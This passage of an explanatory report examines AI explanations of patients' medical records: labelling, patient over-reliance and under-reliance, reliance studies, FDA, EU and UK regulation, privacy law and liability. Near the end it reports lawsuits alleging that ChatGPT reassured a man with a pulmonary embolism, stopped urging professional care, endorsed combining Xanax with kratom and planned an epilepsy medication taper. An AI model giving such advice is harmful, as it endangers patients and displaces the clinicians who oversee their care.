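Even so, a poor review may protect patients better than a label alone. If reviewers catch a third of the clinically significant errors, as in the earlier example, a label would match them only if it led patients to catch as many themselves, which seems optimistic. A hospital can use both review and labels, and the patient may catch an error that the doctor missed.

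Patients are also badly placed to report violations of the law. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) projects only minor enforcement costs, from complaints about doctors who break the rules. But a patient who receives an unlabelled AI message probably thinks a person wrote it, so she has no reason to complain. She can't tell whether the label is missing because a doctor reviewed the message or because the clinic ignored the law.

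The board analysed a June 2024 version of the bill, which apparently provided for a label saying that AI had generated the text and a human had reviewed it. Cavalier and colleagues tested a very similar label, and it hardly lowered satisfaction. California could restore such a label for reviewed messages and require a record that the review took place. The medical record software could use its existing logs to add "Dr. Lee opened your CT report and approved this explanation on Monday at 8:40". If she had approved the draft without opening the report, the software would leave that sentence out.

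## When patients trust an AI explanation too much or too little

If the portal tells the woman that Dr. Lee approved her explanation, she will probably trust it more. That helps her if the text is accurate, but it hurts her if Dr. Lee missed an error. Satisfaction scores rise with trust even when the explanation is wrong, so a higher score doesn't always mean an improvement.

A patient is better off with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. For example, she could rely fairly freely on an AI explanation that restates her three-line CT report, but less on one that sums up a whole year of notes, because models leave out more of a long document.

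### Measuring whether trust is in the right place

Trust is a feeling, so researchers often measure reliance instead, meaning what people do with an explanation. The explanation can be right or wrong, and a patient can accept or reject it.

| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right: "The radiologist recommends another scan" | She books the scan | Under-reliance: she goes on thinking the scan is optional |
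| The AI is wrong: "You do not need another scan" | Over-reliance: she skips the scan | She goes by the report and books the scan |

If a patient just trusts AI more, she will accept its wrong explanations as well as its right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a stricter standard than trust, under which people rely on AI appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

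To test this, researchers have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two rates, which count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. They have long technical names, but "switching rate" and "keeping rate" describe them well enough:

switching rate = people who switched to correct advice ÷ all who were wrong at first and got correct advice

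keeping rate = people who kept their correct answer ÷ all who were right at first and got wrong advice

Suppose 100 volunteers read the nodule report and answer yes or no to "Does the radiologist recommend another scan?" They then read an AI explanation and answer again. For 40 of them, the researchers have planted an error in the explanation.

| First answer | Explanation | Volunteers | Right in the end |
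|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

The switching rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and the keeping rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Correct answers rise from 50 to 62. If a warmer tone makes people trust the explanation more, so that 27 switch to correct advice but only 4 keep their correct answers when the advice is wrong, the total falls to 61, although a survey would probably record higher trust. If the hospital instead shows the report's last line next to the explanation, perhaps 24 still switch and 14 keep their correct answers, and the total rises to 68.

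Neither rate includes the 20 volunteers in the last row, whose misreading matched the planted error. They may be the worst off, because the explanation seems to confirm what they already thought.

Making patients more suspicious isn't the aim either, because real explanations are wrong far less than 40% of the time. Suppose 10,000 patients get an explanation, 1% of the explanations are wrong, and half of the patients would misread the report on their own. At the rates from the first test, 990 patients reject a correct explanation and 30 give up a correct reading for a wrong one. Another 50 misread the report and get a wrong explanation that agrees with them. In total, 1,070 patients misunderstand the report, compared with 5,000 if nobody had an explanation.

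A stern warning might lower the switching rate to 70% and raise the keeping rate to 60%. It would save 10 people from being misled by a wrong explanation, but 495 more would reject a correct one. The warning therefore does more good than harm only if being misled is about 50 times as harmful as holding on to a misreading. That is possible if the misled patients miss a cancer and the others only worry for a few days, but some of the others will also skip their scans.

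This problem does not show up in a common summary measure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) calculates the measure by dividing the share of people who follow correct advice by the share who follow wrong advice. A result of 1 means people follow the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong. In the example, the warning improves this ratio from 1.33 (80% ÷ 60%) to 1.75 (70% ÷ 40%), even though it leaves more patients misinformed. A hospital therefore needs to know how often its explanations are wrong before it can tell whether a warning helps.

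### Can people tell a bad answer from a good one?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024 preprint, published in NEJM AI in 2025) tested how people with no medical training judge AI answers to medical questions. The researchers had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers high in accuracy and 44% low. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

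| Rating | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Would follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information, out of 5 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |

People trusted the less accurate answers only 0.2 points less, and they judged most of them valid. Their willingness to follow the advice didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. In another of the experiments, 98 people guessed who had written each answer, and they were about as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right.

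The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An answer counted as "low accuracy" if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may not have contained a clear mistake. The doctors' answers were quick website notes with typos, and a doctor who took more time might have scored higher. Participants also only imagined being the patient and said what they would do.

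GPT-3 dates from 2020. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings carry over to newer models, which can still make things up. This seems fair for any single error, since newer models write at least as fluently. But newer models are right more often, so the same level of trust in them would be better calibrated.

Patients who read about scans seem to have a similar problem. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* found invented details in 11% of GPT-4o's outputs. In a separate part of the study, 31 patients compared the original report of a simple case with an AI summary, without knowing which was which. They found the summary much easier to read and about equally trustworthy. Their trust was reasonable if the summary was accurate, but the study didn't test whether they would trust a faulty one less.

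Chatbots may also remove a warning sign that people used to get when websites disagreed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that health information on the web is often fragmented and inconsistent, whereas a chatbot combines it into one coherent answer. Someone who finds two websites that disagree about lung nodules at least knows there is something to ask about.

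### Good models, poor results

Under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance. Bean and colleagues tested for it in an experiment published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 members of the public invented medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

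According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did no better than the control group.

Information was lost at two points. First, people left details out of their questions, so the models had less information than when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. Then the models often mentioned the correct condition, but people didn't use it in their final answer. A chatbot may offer several possibilities in one reply, and someone without medical training has no good way to choose between them. This is under-reliance by the definition above, although many of these people probably never decided to reject the advice and just didn't recognise which part of it mattered.

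*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* attributes the first loss to how developers test models. Test cases are usually organized in medical form, with the relevant symptoms already selected. In a clinic, the doctor identifies those symptoms by asking what worries the patient most and following up. The paper therefore proposes measuring whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects an unsafe plan, as well as whether it answers correctly.

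An explanation of a medical record should suffer less from the first loss, because the record supplies the facts. If the woman pastes in her whole report, the model has the size and location of the nodule. The problem comes back if she asks whether the second scan can wait without mentioning that she smokes. The second loss probably affects explanations of records just as much. If an explanation covers the nodule, her heart, a harmless cyst and some wear in her spine, it might mention the second scan in the fifth paragraph, and she might read that without realising it is the one thing she has to act on.

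Newer models have done well with informal questions in tests without real patients. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a follow-up to a test of ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on exam-style questions and on the same cases written in a patient's style. The five models averaged 63.6% with the exam style and 70.1% with the patient style.

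But researchers wrote those messages, and nobody had to make a decision based on the replies, so the test can't show whether newer models have fixed either of the losses that Bean and colleagues found. A model might reduce the first by asking more questions and the second by stating a single clear next step. No repeat of the experiment with ordinary users and 2026 models appears to be public.

### What patients say they want

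Patients are divided about AI explanations that no clinician has checked. In the Emory study of GPT-5 summaries, 28% of the 100 patients said they would be somewhat comfortable with summaries that no physician had edited, and 26% said they would be very comfortable, according to RT Medical. With so few patients, the true total could easily be ten points above or below 54%. The patients had also just used summaries edited by radiologists, so they were judging unedited summaries without having seen any.

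Zhou and colleagues surveyed 275 Australians and found that they wanted a good deal of human involvement. Of the participants, 90.9% agreed that clinicians should remain responsible for the accuracy of what AI produces, the strongest agreement in the survey. Three quarters thought AI might omit or misrepresent something important. Only 16.4% reported high or very high trust in healthcare AI, while about half reported moderate trust.

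In the same survey, 86.9% of respondents expected someone to tell them how to raise concerns about AI tools. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a wish for clear routes to explanation and correction. But the question didn't mention correction, and a complaints address would meet that expectation even if nobody fixed the patient's text.

People's choices fit poorly with how wary they said they were. A large majority preferred GPT-4's summary when they didn't know who had written it, and so did most of those who correctly guessed that it came from AI. They said they liked the summary's warmer tone or its focus on the main points. And 68.4% would rather have an AI summary than none.

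These answers can be consistent, since someone can like a text and still want a doctor to have checked it. But respondents could say they wanted review without giving anything up for it. The survey had no question about how long they would wait, and many people already put health questions to ChatGPT, where no clinician checks the answer. A survey is therefore a good way to find out what patients think is fair, but a hospital needs to observe patients' behavior to learn what they will rely on.

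A survey by the University of California, San Francisco, is closer to the woman's situation. In July 2025, 1,815 US adults read three lung-screening reports, each followed by a ChatGPT summary that a radiologist had checked, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. One report was clear, one was negative for cancer but had other complicated findings, and one was highly suspicious for cancer. People understood more and felt less anxious with the summaries, and more of them said they would wait for their scheduled appointment instead of contacting their doctor the same day.

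*AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* reports that anxiety fell even for the report that suggested cancer. This may be good, since people often fear a report more when they can't understand it. But some participants still misidentified the next step in the more serious cases. If they were also calmer and more willing to wait, the summary may have made them less likely to discover their mistake.

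The survey can't settle this, because all the summaries were accurate and everyone read the original first, so part of the improvement may come from reading about the same scan twice. To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to include some faulty summaries and see whether people noticed.

### Do reasons help people judge advice?

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviewed experiments on whether people judge advice better when the AI gives its reasons, as developers often hope. It found that reasons rarely led people to follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and in many studies made people worse at this.

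In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed correct advice more often when it came with examples than when it came with a list of the features that had influenced the AI. But people shown examples also resisted wrong advice less often than people given no explanation. Either difference could be tiny or quite large.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that giving reasons for the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points overall. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 37.7% of cases with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The authors conclude that the reasons didn't help people tell right advice from wrong advice. The reasons made people follow the AI somewhat more, which helps as long as the AI is usually right.

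Neither experiment tested explanations of medical records, but a patient who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" and gets more justification is in much the same position as the participants.

### Confidence signals and prompts to verify

Bo and colleagues compared other ways to help people judge an LLM's advice. They recruited 400 American online workers, who answered difficult reasoning questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered alone first, then received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the exam questions wrong half the time.

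People answered 36.0% of the exam questions correctly on their own and 46.1% with advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%, so relying on the wrong one lowered their score by 16 points. They also tended to gain more confidence when they had relied on the wrong one, so asking patients how sure they feel is a poor way to find those who have misunderstood.

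One version of the advice marked words in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. This made people more self-reliant on the exam questions, but they seemed to follow good advice less and liked the advice less. The colours may be hard to interpret because they reflect how probable the model found each word. A model could split the probability between "small spot" and "small lump", which mean much the same to a patient, but assign a very high probability to every word of an invented sentence about an earlier scan. The patient would then see a warning on the harmless wording but not on the dangerous invented sentence.

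A warning would be more useful if it came from comparing the explanation with the record, such as "we found no passage in your report that supports this sentence". It should still appear only on the sentence it concerns, and developers would have to test whether patients assume the unmarked sentences are guaranteed to be correct.

Another version added a plain reminder to verify the information, because the model might not know the person's full situation. This was the only measure that improved the ratio of good to bad reliance, and it did so on the exam questions but not with the jar of jellybeans, possibly because people can check an argument by rereading the question but can't count jellybeans they can't see.

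If that is right, "please verify" will help a patient check only some statements. The woman can check the date of her next scan against the last line of her report, but she would need a medical source to check whether most 6 mm nodules are harmless. The prompt should therefore show her what to compare, for example "Your report says 6 to 12 months. Does this explanation say the same?"

Repetition may also weaken the effect. Participants answered four questions in about ten minutes, while a patient with a chronic illness might see the same reminder on every laboratory result for years. Bo and colleagues suggest showing the reminder only where errors are especially likely.

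The third version gave hints and left people to work out the answer themselves. They relied more on their own judgement but took longer. This might suit a student, but few patients would want only hints about whether they need another scan.

### Corrections, published tests and a phone number

A hospital can also try to earn trust by admitting mistakes. Suppose Dr. Lee notices on Monday that the explanation left out the second scan. The hospital could quietly replace the text, and the woman's trust would stay the same, but she might never read the new version. Or it could message her: "We corrected this explanation on Monday. The first version did not mention that you need another CT scan." She would probably trust the next explanation less, as she should if the tool makes such mistakes often.

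A patient who is told that an AI explanation left something out may overreact. Some people avoid an algorithm after they see it fail, even if it is still better than the alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The correction could therefore say how common the problem is, for example that staff found the same omission in 3 of 2,000 explanations. Telling her this would still make the tool look worse than saying nothing, so a hospital that judges its tool by patients' trust will be tempted not to tell her.

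Published independent tests help patients decide whether to use a tool at all. If one chatbot makes a serious error in 1 of 1,000 explanations and another in 1 of 50, a patient should prefer the first. But she can't tell from a single error rate whether her own explanation is wrong. The tests are more useful if the testers report separate rates for normal and abnormal results, and for single reports and long records, because patients can then trust the tool more for one task than for another. The tests also have to cover the current model. If a company publishes only its good results, patients will trust its tool more regardless of its quality.

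Giving patients a clinician to contact could help them judge how much to trust an AI explanation, or it could just make the explanation look safer. A patient who sees a nurse's number may assume that the hospital vouches for the text and never call. The number helps only if patients are more likely to call when the explanation is wrong, and an error that falsely reassures them does not make them more likely to call.

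So it would be better to give patients a reason to call even when they don't doubt the AI explanation. The portal could check the radiologist's report directly and ask every patient whose report recommends a follow-up scan to call and book it. A patient whose AI explanation left out the scan would then learn about it from the booking request, and a nurse could answer her questions with the record on the screen.

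A hospital can test any of these measures before adopting it. It could give volunteers invented reports with AI explanations, plant errors in some, and show a randomly chosen half of the group the new reminder or phone number. Comparing the switching and keeping rates of the two halves would show whether the measure improves judgement or just changes how much people believe. But nobody should plant errors in explanations for real patients, who might act on them.

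### Patients who can't check, or have reason to doubt

Patients with low health literacy have the most to gain from an AI explanation, but they are also the least protected against a wrong one. People can keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong only if they understood the raw report in the first place. Someone who can't make sense of "6 mm solid nodule" has no answer of her own to keep, and suggesting that she compare the explanation with the report won't help her much.

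Sohn Lab's *AI-Generated Summaries Improve Patient Understanding of Radiology Reports* states that the lung-screening summaries helped people with lower English and health literacy most. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* reports more mixed results. People with low English literacy gained the most on the comprehension questions. Anxiety fell more among people with low health literacy than among those with high health literacy, but their comprehension didn't improve more on every measure. If they felt better without understanding much more, that would suggest too much trust. However, the group was small, and participants rated their own literacy.

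The safety of patients who struggle with the text shouldn't depend on how well they check it. A hospital could have a nurse phone them about abnormal results, with an interpreter if necessary, and use teach-back. It should also test its explanations with these patients specifically, because an average over mostly well-educated volunteers can hide a low keeping rate among them.

Other patients distrust the hospital itself, sometimes with good reason. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama to study the disease. A patient may also remember a doctor who dismissed her pain for years before someone found the cause. Shulman and colleagues cite research in which people with complex chronic illnesses doubted that their clinicians knew enough about them and turned to online communities instead.

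If the woman with the nodule has had such an experience, her doubt about the hospital's AI explanation isn't irrational. But skipping the scan would still be against her interest. She could judge the explanation better with the original report, the guideline behind the recommendation, and a doctor or patient advocate outside the hospital who can look at both. A campaign to make her trust the hospital wouldn't help her do that.

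Distrust of the hospital can also lead patients to trust other sources too much. A patient who is sceptical of medicine, like those who thought more highly of the "AI nurse" in Landrum and colleagues' experiment, might ignore Dr. Lee and believe a consumer chatbot that has read less of the patient's record.

A patient may also think an explanation is accurate and still not want to use the tool. In the Australian survey, 66.9% were concerned about what AI tools might do with their health data. Reducing errors does not address that concern, so the hospital has to tell her separately who can read her questions, how long it keeps them and whether the AI company can use them.

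## Who is responsible for an AI explanation

Suppose the woman's AI explanation leaves out the second scan. She never has it, and two years later a surgeon removes a cancer from the same spot. Who is responsible for the omission depends largely on how she got the explanation.

| | Draft that a clinician sends | Portal assistant | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplies the software to the hospital under a contract | Supplies the software to the hospital under a contract | Offers the chatbot directly to the patient |
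| Health provider | Chooses the tool and sets the time for review | Switches the assistant on and decides what it can read | Usually just releases the records when the patient asks |
| Clinician | Approves the text and sends it under her name | May not know about the conversation | Has no part in it |
| Patient | Receives a message from her doctor | Asks the questions | Picks the records, asks the questions and accepts the terms of service |

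Regulators can act before anyone is hurt, mainly by treating the software as a medical device, while courts usually get involved later, when a patient sues.

### When software is a medical device in the US

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exception applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and makers of many riskier ones need its clearance or approval before they can sell them. The 21st Century Cures Act, which also led to the fast release of test results, created an exception for some software that supports medical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January, sets out four conditions:

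- The software doesn't analyse a medical image or signal, such as a CT scan or a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation herself, so she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A draft for Dr. Lee seems to fit. The FDA counts a radiologist's written report as medical information, so a model that reads the three lines about the nodule meets the first two conditions. In one of the agency's examples, which is very close to this case, software proposes a summary of the radiologist's findings for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation from clinical guidelines, and a professional revises and finalises it. A single specific recommendation would strictly fail the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to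 enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software also measured the nodule on the scan, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that software show the professional what information it used and what was missing. Dr. Lee would then see that the model had not used any older scans. The FDA also warns about automation bias, and it doesn't accept software for urgent decisions under this condition because the professional probably wouldn't have time to check. In its examples of routine decisions, the FDA assumes that the professional has enough time, but a doctor with 40 drafts in her inbox may not.

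FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental change.

### What this leaves for patients' tools

The exception covers only software for health professionals. According to the FDA, software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Software that recommends a second scan could therefore be regulated as a device if it gives the recommendation to the woman, but not if it gives the same recommendation to Dr. Lee.

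That doesn't mean the FDA has checked the tool she uses. For patients' software, the agency refers to older policies, including its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). Under that policy, it focuses on devices that could endanger a patient if they didn't work properly. The FDA says it will generally not enforce the rules for lower-risk functions, even if they meet the definition of a device. It does want to oversee, for example, a patient tool that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes, but that is very different from explaining a CT report.

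Here is how the rules would probably apply to the nodule report:

| What the software does | Probable position in the US |
|---|---|
| Drafts an explanation for Dr. Lee to edit | Outside device regulation, or a function for which the FDA doesn't enforce it |
| Tells the woman that the radiologist recommends another scan | Unclear, since the software only passes on somebody else's recommendation |
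| Tells her which follow-up is right for her | A device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules if it considers the risk low |
| Measures the nodule on the CT image | A device, whoever uses it |

One question can move a conversation from the second row to the third. If the woman asks whether the scan can wait until after the summer, any useful answer is a recommendation to a patient.

Makers of patient software might prefer to call it a wellness product. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance from 6 January, covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as sleep trackers. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether these are devices. But this policy doesn't cover a product if its advertising, user interface or functions refer to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or if it recommends a specific clinical action. A wellness product may suggest that the user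 see a professional, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call a reading abnormal. An explanation of the nodule report could hardly be useful under these rules.

Both January documents are non-binding. They describe how the FDA currently interprets the law, and a court could interpret it differently.

### What a disclaimer can do

ChatGPT has a standing notice that it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI's terms also tell users not to treat its answers as their only source of truth or a substitute for professional advice, according to *OpenAI faces mounting lawsuits, state scrutiny over ChatGPT Health* in Becker's Hospital Review.

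A "not for diagnosis" notice is relevant because whether a product is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends. But a federal labelling regulation lets the FDA infer that intent from the product's design and distribution, as well as from what the company says. In its wellness guidance, the FDA also expects a company's marketing to stay within the product's stated use. If a company puts the notice under the chat box but advertises personal answers about lab results, the FDA could give more weight to the advertisement. The notice is probably more convincing for a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their health than for a feature that imports hospital records and explains a result at a click.

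In a lawsuit, the company can use the notice to argue that it warned the patient. She can reply that the warning was too general, or that the chatbot's confident answers contradicted it. The design could also be negligent despite the notice, so a judge or jury would still have to look at how the product worked.

### Devices and human oversight in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, as stated in the label, instructions and sales material. It has no general exception for software that only advises professionals. Software that just stores a record or sends it on is not a device. Software that tells a patient what her result means for her probably is one, while a tool that only puts the report into easier words is harder to classify.

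The next step is to put the device in a risk class. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess software in these classes before sale. For most class I software, the maker does the assessment itself.

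An AI system that is a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires an independent assessment. An explanation tool in class IIa would therefore be high-risk, while one in class I normally wouldn't be. The Act separately lists AI that triages emergency patients as high-risk, which might cover an assistant that decides how urgently a patient needs help.

Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

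- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The hospital has its own duty under Article 26 to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires a clinician to approve every explanation, so a hospital could probably comply by having trained staff monitor a portal assistant and stop it when necessary. The trials with trained physicians suggest that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to avoid it.

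A patient who asks a consumer chatbot about her own scan is not a "deployer" under the Act, because the term excludes personal, non-professional use, so she has no duty to oversee the system. If the chatbot is high-risk, its maker must build in whatever oversight the situation allows.

In 2026 EU lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime.

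### The UK

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software with a medical purpose under 2002 rules that follow an older EU system. Some software that needs an independent assessment in the EU can therefore still fall into the lowest risk class in Great Britain. In 2025 guidance on AI tools that record consultations, NHS England said that generating a summary is likely to make such a product a medical device.

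NHS England also has clinical safety standards for health software that are unusually clear about who is responsible. The maker and the organisation that deploys the software must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards. If a portal assistant left out follow-up scans, both organisations would have a named person to investigate. The standards don't help someone who pastes her report into a consumer chatbot.

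### When a record leaves the hospital

Whether HIPAA protects the nodule report depends on who holds it. The law binds insurers, most providers, and the companies that handle records for them, which it calls business associates. If a hospital has an AI company draft an explanation from the report, it needs a contract with the company limiting what the company may do with the data. Regulators can also penalise the company directly.

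When the woman connects the same report to a consumer chatbot, the company works for her and not for the hospital, so HIPAA generally doesn't apply to the company's copy. The hospital normally can't refuse to send the record just because it distrusts the app. The US health department, which enforces HIPAA, says the hospital isn't liable for what the app does with the data afterwards. A company that offers a consumer chatbot can also work for hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review notes that OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare to health systems under separate contracts and compliance controls.

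Other laws cover some of what HIPAA leaves out:

- **Promises to users.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, for example if it breaks its own privacy policy.
- **Breaches.** The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers personal health records outside HIPAA that can draw data from several sources. A chatbot that collects records from two hospitals would seem to fit. The company must notify users if someone takes their data, and also if it shares the data without their permission. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a drug-discount company, which paid $1.5 million over allegations that it had shared health data with advertisers without telling users.
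- **State law.** Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting or sharing health data beyond what the requested service needs, and consumers can sue under it. California extends its medical confidentiality law to some apps that hold medical information.

The woman's protection therefore depends partly on where she lives and on what the company has promised. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as sensitive whether a hospital or a chatbot company holds it, so a patient keeps the law's protection when she moves her record.

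In June 2026, New York's attorney general led a group of US states that subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it handles consumer and health data, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The states also asked about its treatment of minors and older people, and about design choices that keep users engaged.

### The clinician who approves a faulty draft

If Dr. Lee approves a draft that leaves out the second scan, the woman could sue her for malpractice. The woman would have to show that Dr. Lee fell short of what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and that this caused her injury. Saying that AI wrote the text probably wouldn't help Dr. Lee much, since she could have changed it before sending it under her own name. Courts have barely begun to deal with AI drafts, so they may disagree about how closely a careful doctor has to read one.

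Dr. Lee's response to the radiologist may also matter more than the message. She had a duty to act on the radiologist's recommendation whether or not anyone explained it to the patient. If she ordered the scan and the clinic called twice to book it, the omission in the message may have done little harm. If nobody ordered the scan, an accurate message might have been the patient's last chance to notice.

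Dr. Lee's employer may have to pay too. A US hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, although many hospital doctors aren't employees. The hospital could also be negligent itself if it gave her too many drafts to read properly. Software logs showing that she alone approved drafts within seconds could be evidence against her, while logs showing that the whole department did so could be evidence against the hospital.

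### The provider that deploys an assistant

No clinician approves a portal assistant's answer, so the patient would have to argue that the hospital chose, tested or monitored the assistant carelessly. The hospital might reply that the software company made the mistake. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts and didn't involve medicine, but it's hard to see why a hospital would be treated more leniently.

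The hospital may be able to recover money from the developer if their contract provides for it. This is one reason for the hospital and developer to agree before launch on who must test new model versions and who must report errors.

In many US states, a jury can also reduce the patient's damages if she was partly at fault. The hospital might point out that she could have opened the original report, with the recommendation in its last line, in one click. She could answer that the hospital gave her the explanation because it didn't expect her to understand the report.

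### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Patients can also sue the developer. Under strict product liability, they have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that the company was careless. US courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let such claims against Character.AI go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas and expressions in it. That distinction is hard to draw for a medical explanation. A missing warning system is clearly part of the design, but a statement like "you do not need another scan" is an expression that also results from the app's design.

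EU law also leaves unclear whether a developer is liable for an AI's wrong explanation. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes it easier for claimants to prove technically very complex cases. But it still doesn't count information alone as a product. In an earlier case, a reader was injured after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong sentence about a nodule is information, like the column, while the patient would say that faulty software produced it.

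### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The case closest to an AI explaining medical records is Scott Winters's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in San Francisco in July 2026. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* describes his allegations. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024 and over time shared laboratory results and imaging with it. The chatbot allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and suggested supplements and doses of prescription drugs. When he had dizzy spells in June 2025, it allegedly told him he was safe and could keep recovering in a recliner. The next month, doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs, and concluded that it had probably developed because he had moved so little.

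Winters is suing OpenAI for negligence, strict product liability, invasion of privacy and unfair competition, and claims that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot at first told him to consult a professional but eventually stopped. If that is true, it would weaken any defence that relies on disclaimers. Winters wants damages, a court order that would make ChatGPT end conversations when a user needs immediate medical help, and the suspension of OpenAI's health feature until outsiders have audited it. OpenAI opened the feature to US adults a day after he sued, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

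Other plaintiffs make related claims:

- A Texas couple sued in May 2026. They allege that their 19-year-old son died of an overdose after ChatGPT told him he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal supplement. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was continuously working on safety, Reuters reported.
- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). He ended up in hospital with mental health problems. OpenAI did not respond to CBS News.
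- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI in June, in the first such case by a state, and alleges that the company concealed safety risks.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. The company also argues that attributing people's medical decisions to chatbots alone is an oversimplification. In court this could become an argument about causation, since Winters would have to show that he would have sought help in time without the chatbot's advice. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 and says its current models are better at recognising emergencies. Newer models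 don't affect a claim for past harm, but they make it harder to use his case to argue that the present health feature is dangerous.

None of these allegations has been proven in court so far. They mostly concern months of advice, and a patient suing over a single explanation that omitted a follow-up scan would have much less evidence.

### Guidance that doesn't bind

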